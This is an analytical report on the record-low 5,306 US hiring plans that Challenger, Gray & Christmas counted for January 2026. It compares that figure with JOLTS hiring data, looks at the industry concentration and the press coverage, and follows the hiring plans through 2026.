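# The record-low 5,306 US hiring plans of January 2026 and what they showed about employers

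## What was reported in February 2026

On 5 February 2026, the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that US employers had announced plans in January to hire 5,306 people, the lowest January figure since the firm began tracking hiring plans in 2009. Many took the figure as a sign that employers were cautious and that companies were hiring few people, which are two different claims. The figure was small compared with the roughly 6.5 million vacancies US employers had at the time.

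Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the workers they dismiss find new jobs. James Challenger founded it in 1966, a few years after a law firm dismissed him for taking time off, and it was the first such firm in the US, according to Wikipedia's *Challenger, Gray & Christmas*. The firm also publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that employers have announced. Financial markets consider this report important, according to the economics blog Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026). Hiring takes up a small part of it. The February release, *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026), has four sentences on hiring and two tables at the back.

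Challenger counts announced hiring plans, which are the jobs employers have publicly said they intend to fill. It also counts announced job cuts, which are the jobs employers have said they will eliminate, whether or not anyone has left yet.

The government's measures come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which covers about 21,000 workplaces each month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* gives the full definitions. A job opening is a vacant position that an employer is actively trying to fill from outside, with work that could start within 30 days. A hire is a person added to a payroll during the month, including a replacement for someone who left. A separation is a person leaving a payroll for any reason, such as quitting, a layoff or retirement. Payroll growth is the monthly change in the number of jobs, which equals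 hires minus separations. For example, a hospital that loses 30 nurses in a month and replaces them all without making the vacancies public has made 30 hires, but its payroll has not grown and it has announced no hiring plan.

Challenger reported that January's 5,306 hiring plans were 13% below the 6,089 of January 2025 and 49% below the 10,496 of December 2025. The previous January low, from 2024, was only 70 plans higher. In its next monthly report, the firm left January's figure unchanged and put February's at 12,755 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026).

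### The industries behind the 5,306

Challenger sorts hiring plans into 30 industries, and in January 2026 only 13 of them had any. Insurance had 2,500, or 47% of the total. Industrial goods followed with 779, then energy with 430, consumer products with 415 and government with 400. The other eight industries had 782 between them, including just 18 in the automotive industry and 10 in education.

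The table shows these figures beside those for the two months the firm used for comparison. A dash means the firm listed no plans for that industry.

| Industry | January 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | – | 167 | 2,500 |
| Industrial goods | 268 | 941 | 779 |
| Energy | – | 680 | 430 |
| Consumer products | – | 701 | 415 |
| Government | – | 58 | 400 |
| Aerospace and defense | 696 | 2,798 | 120 |
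| Automotive | 1,800 | 1,528 | 18 |
| Technology | 2,780 | 515 | – |
| Finance | 75 | 200 | – |
| Retail | – | 168 | – |
| Warehousing | – | 500 | – |
| All others | 470 | 2,240 | 644 |
| Total | 6,089 | 10,496 | 5,306 |

Technology, retail, finance and warehousing are all large employers, but none of them had an entry in January 2026. This was close to normal for the month in three of the four industries, since retail and warehousing had no entry in January 2025 either and finance had only 75 plans. The change was in technology, which had 2,780 plans in January 2025. Together with the automotive industry's 1,800, these made up three quarters of that month's total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas pointed out in *January 2025 Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Rise 28% to 49,795* (2025) that technology and automotive were also two of the largest job cutters that month.

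The two totals are close, but they came mostly from different industries. Only aerospace, automotive, health care and industrial goods had plans in both Januaries. Insurance supplied nearly half of the plans in January 2026, and technology supplied nearly half in January 2025. Excluding those industries leaves 2,806 plans in 2026 and 3,309 in 2025. The 13% fall therefore did not come from employers across the economy each cutting their plans by about an eighth.

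The fall from December was also concentrated in a few industries. Aerospace and automotive hiring plans dropped by a combined 4,188, about four fifths of the net fall of 5,190. Insurance plans rose from 167 to 2,500, and without that increase January's total would have been below 3,000.

Challenger does not name the employer or employers that planned to hire 2,500 people in insurance. The most likely candidate is the car insurer GEICO. On 15 January 2026, it published a press release about its offices in Richardson, Texas, with "2,500 new jobs" in the headline (GEICO, 2026). The number is the same and the date fits, but there is no other evidence for the link.

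If GEICO is the source, the insurance entry overstates what was new in January. The company's total for the area included 500 positions announced in December 2024 and more than 1,000 announced in March 2025. Only the other 1,000, which GEICO planned to add over the next two years, were new. Counting only those for insurance would lower the national total for January to about 3,800. Challenger may have counted some of the older jobs before, since its 2025 insurance figures are large enough to include an announcement of about 1,000 in March, though the published tables do not break down that month by industry.

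A single insurer has probably accounted for all of the insurance industry's reported hiring plans before. In April 2025 the industry had 12,000 of the month's 16,191 hiring plans, according to a data note from the exchange operator CME Group (2025). That spring, Fortune (2025) reported that the insurer Progressive planned to hire 12,000 people by the end of the year. As with GEICO, the only evidence for the link is that the figures and dates match. If both matches are right, the timing of one company's press release can greatly change the monthly total Challenger reports. If GEICO had waited three weeks, January's total would have been 2,806 and February's 15,255, without any change in employers' intentions.

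### The job cuts in the same report

The hiring figure came out alongside a count of 108,435 job cuts that employers announced in January, the most for that month since 2009, when the count was 241,749. The January 2026 total was more than double the 49,795 of January 2025 and three times the 35,553 of December. UPS and Amazon accounted for 42% of it. UPS, the delivery company, announced 30,000 cuts as it wound down its work for Amazon, and Amazon announced 16,000 as it removed layers of management. Without those two companies, the total would have been 62,435, above January 2025 but well below the 82,307 of January 2024. Health care employers announced 17,107 cuts, their most in any month since April 2020, which Challenger attributed to inflation, labor costs and lower payments from the public insurance programs Medicaid and Medicare. Across all industries, employers cited lost contracts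 for 30,784 cuts, nearly all of them at UPS. They cited market and economic conditions for 28,392 and artificial intelligence for 7,624.

### How the press presented the two numbers

The firm itself first paired the surge in job cuts with the record-low hiring. The web version of its release, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), had the headline "January Job Cuts Surge; Lowest January Hiring on Record". Four weeks earlier, the headline of its December report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), also mentioned the highest December hiring since 2022. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, called that combination "a positive sign". Both headlines were accurate, but the hiring plans behind them differed by only about 5,000 jobs, in a country with millions of vacancies.

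Most news outlets led with the job cuts and treated hiring as a supporting detail. Bloomberg's story, published by Bloomberg Law as *US Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for a January Since 2009* (2026), gave the 5,306 figure in its second paragraph. Fox Business' *January layoffs rose to the highest level for the month since 2009* (2026) gave it in the last lines. CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026) mentioned hiring in its headline but never gave the figure. It included Andy Challenger's comment that employers were "less-than-optimistic" about 2026, but he was talking about the job cuts. The Associated Press left out hiring plans. Its story, *US job openings fall to 6.5 million, fewest since 2020* (Wiseman, 2026), led with the government's count of vacancies and mentioned Challenger only for the cuts.

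CNN gave the most attention to the hiring figure. In *The job market was already ‘slim pickings,’* Wallace (2026) reported the 5,306 alongside several other releases from the same week. Job openings had fallen to 6.54 million at the end of December, the lowest since September 2020. The payroll company ADP estimated that private employers had added only 22,000 jobs in January, and new weekly claims for unemployment benefits had jumped to 231,000. The official jobs report for January would normally have led the coverage, but a brief federal shutdown had delayed it until 11 February, so for a few days journalists had to rely on private counts and December data. Wallace took the week's data as further confirmation of a "low-hire, low-fire" slog, in which employers hire few people and lay off few.

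The highest January total for job cuts since 2009 does not fit well with the "low-fire" half of that phrase. Wallace partly addressed this by explaining that Challenger counts intentions, so the actual losses might come months later or be smaller. The same caution applies to the hiring plans, but the article did not apply it to them. It also described the cuts as limited to five industries, but those were only the five with the most cuts, and the firm had listed cuts in 29 of its 30 industries.

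Hiring plans were more concentrated than job cuts, but readers had little chance of learning this. Among these accounts, only a note for traders from CME Group (2026) reported that insurance made up 47% of planned hires, and it described the hiring intentions as mostly in a few narrow industries. Based on the two headline numbers, employers announced about 20 job cuts for every planned hire, up from 8 in January 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from the cuts. If hiring plans had held at their 2025 level, the ratio would still have been about 18.

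Some outlets also reported plans as if they had already been carried out. Wiseman wrote that companies had "slashed" more than 108,000 jobs, and CBS News listed the industries that had "dismissed" the most employees, although UPS had only said what it planned to do during the year. Morris (2026), in *Layoffs last month marked the worst January since 2009* on the business site Quartz, did the same with hiring plans, writing that "new hires came in at just 5,306". Read literally, that would mean American employers hired only about 5,000 people in a month. Wiseman reported a government count of 3.2 million people quitting their jobs in December alone, and replacing just 1% of them would have taken 32,000 hires.

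## What an announced hiring plan counts and what it leaves out

Most employers hire without announcing how many people they want. Challenger counts only announced plans, so its total can be tiny in a month when employers hire millions of people.

### How Challenger collects hiring plans

Challenger, Gray & Christmas has explained how it finds job cuts but has disclosed little about how it finds hiring plans. *Job Cut Announcements Surge to 9K; Many Industries Desperate for Workers* (2020) lists its sources for cuts as media reports, company announcements, filings with the US financial markets regulator, and the notices that large employers must send to state governments before mass layoffs. *COVID-19 Has Claimed Over 3K Jobs, Over 9M Threatened* (2020), published two days earlier, explained that the count covered only publicly announced cuts. The count therefore left out the staff of bars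 and restaurants that 13 states had just ordered to close.

The firm probably finds hiring plans in the same press releases and news stories. But employers do not have to notify a state before they hire, so hiring has no equivalent of the layoff notices. An employer can decide whether to publicize its hiring plans and whether to give a number.

Tom Moeller, an economist at the data company Haver Analytics, describes the method differently in *Challenger Job Cuts Rise Slightly But Hiring Surges* (2013). He writes that Challenger "samples" firms' hiring plans, which suggests a survey. The January 2026 figures look more like a collection of announcements. They have no entry for retail, for example, and a survey of employers would very likely find at least one retailer with plans to hire.

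Challenger revealed one of its rules in September 2025, when federal agencies were reversing some of the layoffs they had made earlier that year. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August; YTD Total Highest Since 2020* (2025) counted 5,656 rescinded layoffs and attempts to rehire people as hiring plans, more than the total for all employers in January 2026. Some of these plans may not have involved a hire, because the workers had never left the payroll.

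The firm's monthly reports also do not give the number of employers behind each hiring total, although Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025) gives a figure for cuts, nearly 450 separate plans in October 2025. The reports do not explain whether the firm counts a multiyear hiring plan in full when the employer announces it, though the probable match with GEICO suggests that it does.

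Challenger, Gray & Christmas also does not explain what happens when an employer drops a plan. Its January 2026 report gave the same figures for January to October 2025 as its autumn reports, so the firm does not seem to have removed any dropped plans. The start of the series is also unclear. The firm says it began tracking hiring plans in 2009, but *U.S. Challenger Reports Job Market Healing* (Moeller, 2011) gave a total of 118,600 for 2008. If the firm has changed how widely it searches since then, its records partly reflect that change.

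### Three employers and four measures

Three invented employers show how far the measures can differ. A hospital replaces 200 nurses without announcing it, a carmaker announces 2,000 jobs over four years, and a retailer announces 100,000 holiday jobs.

| Employer | Hiring plan | Job openings | Hires | Payroll growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, January | None | Any jobs still vacant at the end of the month | 200 in January | None |
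| Carmaker, January | Probably 2,000 in January | None until the jobs could start within 30 days | At least 2,000 over four years | Up to 2,000 over four years |
| Retailer, September | 100,000 in September | Mostly in the autumn | 100,000, mostly from October to December | Up 100,000 by December, then back down |

The hospital's hiring shows up in JOLTS but not in Challenger's count or in payroll growth. The hospital may not report any job openings, because JOLTS counts only those that exist on the last business day of the month. If one nurse leaves on the 5th and another starts on the 20th, JOLTS counts a separation and a hire but no opening.

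A lot of this unannounced hiring happens in health care. In January 2026, Challenger counted 120 hiring plans at health care providers and makers of health products. Employers in health care and social assistance made about 811,000 hires that month, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

Challenger's January total probably includes all 2,000 of the carmaker's planned jobs, possibly years before JOLTS counts any openings or hires. The carmaker will need to hire more than 2,000 people to fill them, since some will quit. If it abandons the plan in the second year, the January total will probably still include all 2,000 jobs.

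The retailer's jobs raise hiring plans in September and payrolls a month or two later. When the jobs end after Christmas, JOLTS counts each one as a separation. The government's headline payroll figures show little of this rise and fall because seasonal adjustment removes patterns that repeat every year.

Challenger does not seem to count the end of holiday jobs as job cuts. Employers had announced 372,520 seasonal jobs by the end of October 2025, but the firm counted only 143,988 cuts of all kinds in December and January combined. The difference between the hiring plans and the job cuts it counts is therefore not an estimate of how many jobs employers are adding or losing.

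### One announced plan for every thousand hires

Employers made 5,186,000 hires in January 2026, before seasonal adjustment. The 5,306 announced hiring plans equal 0.10% of that number, or about one for every 1,000 hires. The seasonally adjusted figure of 5,294,000 gives almost the same result. The February edition of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) raised the seasonally adjusted figure by 53,000, a routine revision about ten times as large as Challenger's count for the month.

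Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2013 January Job Cut Report* (2013) described hiring announcements as "a small fraction of the actual hiring activity in the economy", even though the firm had counted 60,585 plans that month, more than 11 times as many as in January 2026.

The fraction is so small partly because much hiring happens in small workplaces. Those with fewer than 50 employees made 55% of private-sector hires in January 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some are branches of large chains, but an independent restaurant has little reason to publicly announce that it is hiring two waiters.

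A small sample can be accurate if it is representative. JOLTS is also a sample, but the Bureau selects its workplaces at random within groups based on industry, region and size. Employers enter Challenger's count by announcing their plans, and those that do are more likely to be large companies opening a new site or preparing for Christmas. Their plans may therefore change very differently from hiring in general.

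### Holiday hiring and the calendar

Challenger counted 1,494 hiring plans in August 2025, 117,313 in September, 283,138 in October and 9,074 in November. September and October accounted for 79% of the year's 507,647 plans.

Nearly all of this jump came from holiday jobs. They made up 100,800 of September's plans, including 50,000 at the costume retailer Spirit Halloween. In October, Amazon alone announced 250,000. The pattern was similar ten years earlier. Haver Analytics' *Challenger Job Cut Announcements Ease* reports that hiring plans fell from 492,306 in September 2015 to 86,107 in October, and its *Challenger Job Cut Announcements Decline Sharply* (2015) reports a further fall to 10,026 in November.

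Challenger does not seasonally adjust its counts, so a difference between neighboring months can mostly reflect the time of year. Its count of announced hiring plans, for example, rose 190-fold from August to October 2025. Comparing the same month in different years avoids this problem, and *Challenger Report December 2025* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) does so for the December total.

The 49% drop from December 2025 to January 2026 is harder to interpret. Over the previous nine winters, hiring plans fell between December and January five times and rose four times, so there is no obvious reason to treat the drop as seasonal.

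Even comparisons with the same month a year earlier can mislead when a large employer announces its hiring in a different month. October's total rose more than sevenfold, from 35,202 in 2023 to 266,743 in 2024. Amazon announced 250,000 holiday jobs in both years, but apparently did so in September in 2023 and in October in 2024. The combined total for September and October rose only 7%.

Industry comparisons have a similar problem because Challenger seems to have moved Amazon from retail to technology. Amazon's 250,000 planned jobs in October 2025 appeared under technology, which had 250,466 plans that month. In October 2024, the running total for technology grew by only 46, while the one for retail grew by 258,000. This change accounts for more than half of the apparent fall in retail hiring plans, from 535,960 in the first ten months of 2024 to 112,705 in the same period of 2025.

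A company can also drop off the list while still hiring. UPS announced 125,000 seasonal jobs in 2024, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas had no entry for it in 2025. Target's number fell from 100,000 to 4,200. These two companies account for about three quarters of the fall in announced seasonal hiring that year. The list does not show whether a company hired fewer people or stopped publishing a number.

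Employers in UPS's industry still hired many people. Challenger counted only 353 hiring plans in transportation for all of 2025, but employers in transportation, warehousing and utilities made 356,000 hires in December alone, although that figure probably includes some of Amazon's warehouse workers.

### Record hiring plans during the 2020 collapse

In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic shut down much of the US economy, Challenger counted 824,610 hiring plans, about 155 times the January 2026 figure. The total for 2020 was 3.19 million, well above the total for any other year from 2016 to 2025.

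Employment was collapsing at the same time. Separations rose from 5.7 million in February 2020 to a record 16.3 million in March, while hires fell from 6.0 million to 5.2 million, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor market dynamics during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In April, payrolls shrank by 20.5 million jobs and unemployment reached 14.7%, according to the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2020).

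Both sets of numbers can be right because most of the employers announcing jobs were not the ones losing workers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2020 March Job Cut Report* (2020) attributed 821,210 of the announced jobs to the pandemic. Supermarkets and pizza chains needed staff because people were eating at home, and Amazon wanted 100,000 more workers for its warehouses and deliveries. Meanwhile, restaurants, hotels and entertainment venues were closing.

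The largest plan came from the grocery delivery company Instacart, which wanted 300,000 more people to shop for its customers. That was more than a third of March's total. But these shoppers were independent contractors, and the company was looking for them across North America over three months, according to Instacart (2020). JOLTS does not count independent contractors as hires, and payroll employment does not include them, so Instacart could have met its whole target without adding to either measure.

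In April, Instacart announced plans to hire another 250,000 workers (Abril, 2020, *Instacart to hire 250,000 more workers amid soaring demand*). Toronto was one of the places where it needed them most. If Challenger included the full number, this plan made up 88% of April's total of 285,639.

Hiring plans also don't count job losses. Even if all 824,610 planned jobs had been on US payrolls and started in March, they would have offset only about 5% of that month's separations.

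Challenger's count of job cuts did not correct for this. The 222,288 cuts it recorded in March left out the hundreds of thousands of workers whom employers had furloughed, or sent home without formally ending their jobs. Its figures therefore showed almost four planned hires for every planned cut in one of the worst months on record for American workers. For the full year, the hiring plans it counted exceeded the job cuts by about 890,000, while official data showed 8.4 million more separations than hires.

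Announced hiring plans fell in May 2020 even as hiring recovered. Employers made a record 8.3 million hires that month, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, but Challenger counted only 38,981 hiring plans, its second-lowest monthly total of the year. Many of the hires were probably people returning to their old jobs as lockdowns eased. The bureau's JOLTS survey counts a worker who returns after a layoff of more than seven days as a hire, but a restaurant bringing back its cooks has no need to announce it.

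The pandemic was an extreme case, and the two measures may move more closely together in ordinary times. But it shows that announced hiring can reach a record high while employers as a whole are cutting jobs.

### Do hiring plans predict hiring?

The closest published test of this question covers job cuts. Moeller reported a 67% correlation over ten years between the three-month average of announced job cuts and the three-month change in payroll employment. This means that a straight-line relationship with announced cuts accounts for about 45% of the variation in payroll changes.

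Moeller discussed hiring plans in the same note but gave no correlation for them. In December 2015, Haver Analytics again gave a correlation only for job cuts, this time 68%. The correlation for cuts does not necessarily hold for hiring plans. The ten years before 2013 included the 2008–09 recession, when job cuts rose sharply and payrolls shrank, but Challenger's hiring series had barely begun.

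A rough comparison of the annual totals shows how loosely hiring plans and hires are connected.

| Year | Announced hiring plans | Hires | Plans per 1,000 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,018,428 | 68.6 million | 15 |
| 2019 | 1,207,751 | 70.0 million | 17 |
| 2020 | 3,190,862 | 73.1 million | 44 |
| 2024 | 769,953 | 64.5 million | 12 |
| 2025 | 507,647 | 63.0 million | 8 |

Plans and hires moved in the same direction from 2018 to 2019, from 2019 to 2020 and from 2024 to 2025, but by very different amounts. In 2020, plans rose by 164% and hires by 4%, while payroll growth fell. In 2025, plans fell by 34% and hires by 2%. A large fall in announced plans can therefore accompany a very small fall in hiring.

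Announced hiring plans also did not track actual hires in the months around January 2026. Plans halved between December and January, while seasonally adjusted hires barely changed. In February, plans more than doubled to 12,755, but the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that hires fell by 498,000 to 4.8 million.

These comparisons do not rule out a delayed effect, since an announced job may take months or years to fill. A proper test would have to allow for that delay and separate out holiday jobs and very large single announcements such as Instacart's, which could otherwise determine the result.

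## How unusual the January figure was

Employers announced fewer hiring plans in January 2026 than in any other January from 2009 onward, but only 70 fewer than in January 2024. January 2026 was the third January in a row with very few hiring plans, and the number began to rise in February.

### The Januaries from 2009 to 2026

The table gives the hiring plans Challenger counted each January and their rank, with 1 as the lowest.

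| Year | January plans | Rank | Year | January plans | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 24,000 | 9 | 2018 | 41,890 | 13 |
| 2010 | 31,381 | 11 | 2019 | 74,040 | 16 |
| 2011 | 29,492 | 10 | 2020 | 23,229 | 8 |
| 2012 | 7,568 | 5 | 2021 | 72,063 | 15 |
| 2013 | 60,585 | 14 | 2022 | 77,630 | 17 |
| 2014 | 6,312 | 4 | 2023 | 32,764 | 12 |
| 2015 | 8,774 | 7 | 2024 | 5,376 | 2 |
| 2016 | 8,362 | 6 | 2025 | 6,089 | 3 |
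| 2017 | 136,501 | 18 | 2026 | 5,306 | 1 |

The counts from 2016 onward come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and Tom Moeller of Haver Analytics published most of the earlier ones. The January 2009 figure of about 24,000 is an estimate based on Moeller (2010), *Challenger Indicates Labor Market Deterioration*, which reported that the 31,381 plans of January 2010 were 30.9% above those of a year earlier.

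The February 2026 release compared both job cuts and hiring plans with 2009, but for different reasons. January 2009 had more job cuts than January 2026. For hiring plans, 2009 is the year the firm says its count began. January 2009 had more than four times as many hiring plans as January 2026, even though the country was in a severe recession.

The Challenger, Gray & Christmas release also misdates the previous low of 5,376 hiring plans. The text dates it to January 2023, but the table at the back lists it under January 2024. The table is almost certainly right, because its monthly figures, including 32,764 for January 2023, match those in the firm's reports before and after this one.

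A margin of 70 jobs is very small for this kind of count. One more announcement of 100 jobs, as many as the food industry planned, would have left the record with 2024. Of the 13 industries with any hiring plans in January 2026, 11 had at least that many. Challenger may also have counted about 1,500 GEICO jobs twice, which is more than 20 times the margin. Removing them would make the January 2026 figure even lower, but the figures for earlier Januaries may also include other companies' older plans.

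Seven of the 18 Januaries had fewer than 9,000 hiring plans, and the other 11 had more than 23,000. The median was about 27,000, five times the 2026 figure, but six other Januaries had totals close to 2026's. The gap between the two groups probably comes from very large announcements, since a single plan for 20,000 jobs would move a January from the lower group to the upper one.

The 5,306 hiring plans of January 2026 were a record low for January, but only the seventh-lowest count among the 121 months from January 2016 to January 2026. The count was lower in December 2023, May and July 2024, and June, July and August 2025. CME Group describes the 1,494 plans of August 2025 as the lowest in the series.

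The record also disappears when January is combined with December or February. Employers announced 15,802 hiring plans in December 2025 and January 2026, more than in the same two months of either of the previous two winters (14,088 and 8,398). They announced 18,061 in January and February 2026, compared with 15,693 in the same months of 2024 and 15,901 in 2016. The counts in *Challenger Job Cut Announcements Decline to Three-Month Low* (Moeller, 2014) add up to 17,366 for those months of 2014.

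### When the record began

Challenger, Gray & Christmas dated the start of its hiring record to 2009, but less than two years before, it had given the year as 2005. *Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Surge in August 2024* (2024) described the 79,697 hiring plans of January to August 2024 as the lowest for that period since tracking began in 2005, below the previous low of 80,387 in 2008. Moeller's 2010 note also gives a total of 365,583 for 2007.

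Neither source gives separate figures for the Januaries of 2005 to 2008, so one of those months could have had fewer than 5,306 hiring plans. January 2008 is an obvious candidate because the first eight months of that year had almost the same total as the first eight months of 2024, and January 2024 had only 5,376 plans.

The older counts may not be comparable with the recent ones, though. Subtracting the January to August total for 2008 from the annual total of 118,600 leaves about 38,000 plans for the last four months, compared with about 767,000 in the same months of 2016. Challenger probably left out most holiday jobs in 2008. The firm says it began tracking seasonal hiring plans in 2012. The financial crisis surely reduced holiday hiring in 2008 too, but it is unlikely to explain a 95% difference.

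A change in method might also explain why Challenger now starts the record in 2009, although neither release gives a reason for the new date. Good evidence supports the claim that January 2026 was the lowest January since 2009. It may or may not be the lowest the firm has ever counted, because the figures for four earlier Januaries could be higher or lower.

### The odds of a record low

If the 18 January figures had come in random order, the latest would have had a 1 in 18 chance (about 6%) of being the lowest.

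January's record low was unlikely but not extraordinary, especially since a record low in any other month could have made a similar headline. If each of the 12 months had an independent 1 in 18 chance of setting a record low for that month, the chance of at least one such record in a year would be 1 − (17/18)¹², or about 50%.

The last three Januaries together look much more unusual, because they are also the three lowest of the 18. There are 816 ways to choose three Januaries from 18, so if the order were random, the chance that the last three would be the lowest is 1 in 816, or about 0.1%. January 2016 had 8,362 plans, so it does not affect this result. The next lowest was January 2014, which had only 223 more plans than January 2025.

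The figure of 1 in 816 exaggerates how surprising this was, because it is calculated as if each January's count were unrelated to the next. Low Januaries tend to come together. The seven with fewer than 9,000 plans were in 2012, 2014 to 2016, and 2024 to 2026. Over the 18 years, the series switches between this low group and the higher one five times, compared with an average of between eight and nine if the order were random.

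The clustering is clearer in the monthly counts. Only 11 of the 95 months from January 2016 to November 2023 had fewer than 10,000 hiring plans, compared with 14 of the 26 months from December 2023 to January 2026. Over those roughly two years, employers may have been planning less hiring, large companies may have stopped publicizing their plans, or Challenger may have found fewer of them.

If announced hiring dropped to a lower level around the start of 2024 and stayed there, the low January figures of 2024, 2025 and 2026 had a common cause, and the latest had a 1 in 3 chance of being the lowest. Together, the three figures are good evidence that announced hiring had been low for some time, but the new record is only weak evidence that anything got worse in January 2026.

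Choosing the last three Januaries after seeing the data also makes the pattern look less likely than it was. Someone looking for a pattern could just as easily have noticed a record for the last two or the last four.

### What followed earlier low Januaries

Some of the lowest January figures came at the start of good years for employment. *Challenger Indicates A Jump in Job Cuts* (Moeller, 2012) reported 7,568 hiring plans for January 2012, about half as many as in December and 74% fewer than in January 2011. The country added about two million jobs that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll figures.

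The contrast between hiring plans and job growth was greater in 2014. Employers announced 6,312 hiring plans that January, 90% fewer than in January 2013, and only 6,860 in March. But payrolls grew by about three million that year, more than in any other year of the decade. In 2015 the January count was 8,774, and payrolls grew by well over two million. In January 2009 employers announced about 24,000 plans, but the country lost about five million jobs that year.

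The low January counts in 2024 and 2025 were followed by slower payroll growth, particularly in 2025. Low January counts have therefore come before both strong and weak years, and there are too few cases to show whether weak years are more likely after them.

January is also a poor guide to Challenger's own total for the year. January 2013 had nearly ten times as many hiring plans as January 2014, but the full-year total was lower in 2013 (764,206) than in 2014 (821,506), according to Moeller's *Challenger Job Cut Announcements Surge* (2015). Moeller's *U.S. Challenger Layoffs Are Another Sign Of Firming Job Market* reports 31,381 plans in January 2010 but only 402,638 for the whole year. January is a poor guide mainly because holiday jobs announced in the autumn make up so much of the annual total.

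The result is different without the autumn months. The next table lists the years from 2016 in order of their January counts, with the hiring plans employers announced from February to August.

| Year | January | February to August |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5,306 | 114,519 |
| 2024 | 5,376 | 74,321 |
| 2025 | 6,089 | 81,537 |
| 2016 | 8,362 | 93,541 |
| 2020 | 23,229 | 1,719,804 |
| 2023 | 32,764 | 103,216 |
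| 2018 | 41,890 | 218,782 |
| 2021 | 72,063 | 592,011 |
| 2019 | 74,040 | 437,811 |
| 2022 | 77,630 | 705,444 |
| 2017 | 136,501 | 434,522 |

After each of the four Januaries with fewer than 9,000 hiring plans, employers announced fewer than 115,000 over the next seven months. In six of the other seven years, they announced more than 200,000. A low January therefore seems to be a sign that announcements will stay low until the autumn, but not that employers will hire fewer people. Of the four years, 2026 had the lowest January count but the most plans in the months that followed. Its total for those months was also higher than that of 2023, when the January count was six times as high.

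### Hiring plans from December 2025 to November 2026

The next table shows US hiring plans from December 2025, the month before the record low. The figures up to August come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) and the firm's earlier reports.

| Month | Hiring plans | A year earlier | Change | Largest industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10,496 | 7,999 | +31% | Aerospace and defense 2,798; automotive 1,528 |
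| January 2026 | 5,306 | 6,089 | −13% | Insurance 2,500; industrial goods 779 |
| February | 12,755 | 34,580 | −63% | Automotive 8,300; aerospace and defense 1,200 |
| March | 32,826 | 13,198 | +149% | Entertainment and leisure 8,071; aerospace and defense 5,450 |
| April | 10,049 | 16,191 | −38% | Government 2,350; technology 1,980 |
| May | 19,536 | 9,683 | +102% | Technology 11,250; electronics 3,158 |
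| June and July | 27,028 | 6,391 | +323% | Aerospace and defense 4,840; technology 3,751 |
| August | 12,325 | 1,494 | +725% | Aerospace and defense 4,025; technology 2,520 |
| September to November | about 556,000 | 409,525 | about +36% | – |

The December 2025 count was the highest for that month since 2022, but that comparison covers only two earlier Decembers, with 3,022 plans in 2023 and 7,999 in 2024. Every December from 2018 to 2022 had more plans, so the count was only weak support for the "positive sign" that Andy Challenger had seen.

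#### February and March

February's increase came from car companies and their suppliers, which announced 8,300 of the month's 12,755 hiring plans. But Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026) emphasized that the total for January and February was down from 40,669 in the same months of 2025.

That fall also came from one industry. Entertainment and leisure had 28,000 hiring plans in February 2025 and only 90 in February 2026. Excluding that industry, hiring plans for the first two months of the year rose 41%, from 12,669 in 2025 to 17,871 in 2026.

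March was the first month of 2026 in which hiring plans came from a wide range of industries, 21 of Challenger's 30, compared with 13 in January. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) attributed just over 21% of the month's plans to summer jobs. The remaining plans, about 26,000, were nearly twice the total for March 2025. Aerospace, government, consumer products and automotive each had about 4,000 or more planned hires.

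#### April and May

Hiring plans fell by 69% in April, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas predicted that they would "remain muted". The total for the year so far was 13% lower than at the same point in 2025. The firm blamed most of this decline on entertainment and leisure, but plans in that industry had fallen by 19,739, more than twice the overall drop of 9,122, so plans in all other industries combined had risen by 25%.

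The prediction was wrong at first, since hiring plans nearly doubled in May. Technology companies announced 11,250 of that month's 19,536 planned hires, after announcing only 250 in the whole first quarter. They also announced 38,242 job cuts in May, their most since August 2024. Some companies may have cut some kinds of jobs while adding others.

May also brought the year-to-date total above 2025's for the first time, by 80,472 to 79,741. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) still described hiring announcements as historically low by pre-pandemic standards. They were low compared with 2017, 2018 and 2019, which each had more than 200,000 plans by the end of May, but higher than the 63,187 in 2016.

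#### The summer

By the end of August, employers had announced 119,825 hiring plans for the year, up 37% from 87,626 in the same period of 2025 and the highest total for those months since 2023. No month after January had fewer than 10,000 plans, so the run of very low counts that began in late 2023 seems to have ended with January's record low.

Nearly all of the 37% increase came in the summer. From January to May, the 2026 total was only 731 higher than the 2025 total, but from June to August it was 31,468 higher, mainly because summer 2025 was exceptionally weak, with just 7,885 plans. Summer 2026 had five times as many, but its 39,353 plans were close to the 38,716 of summer 2016 and the 34,147 of summer 2023. The increase for August was 725% because August 2025 was the lowest month in the series, while August 2026 was an ordinary month.

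The increase over the first eight months was spread across many industries, with plans rising in 22 of the 30 and falling in six. Technology rose the most, from 5,570 to 19,751, followed by aerospace and defense, from 4,786 to 16,541, and automotive, from 6,221 to 14,937. The largest falls were in entertainment and leisure and in insurance, where the 2025 totals included the 28,000 plans announced in February and the 12,000 announced in April. Without those two industries, the total more than doubled, from 46,592 to 103,619.

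Challenger put the share from manufacturing industries at 46%, and plans in those industries can take years to turn into jobs. Of the year's 14,937 automotive plans, 12,240 came in February and March and none came in April or May.

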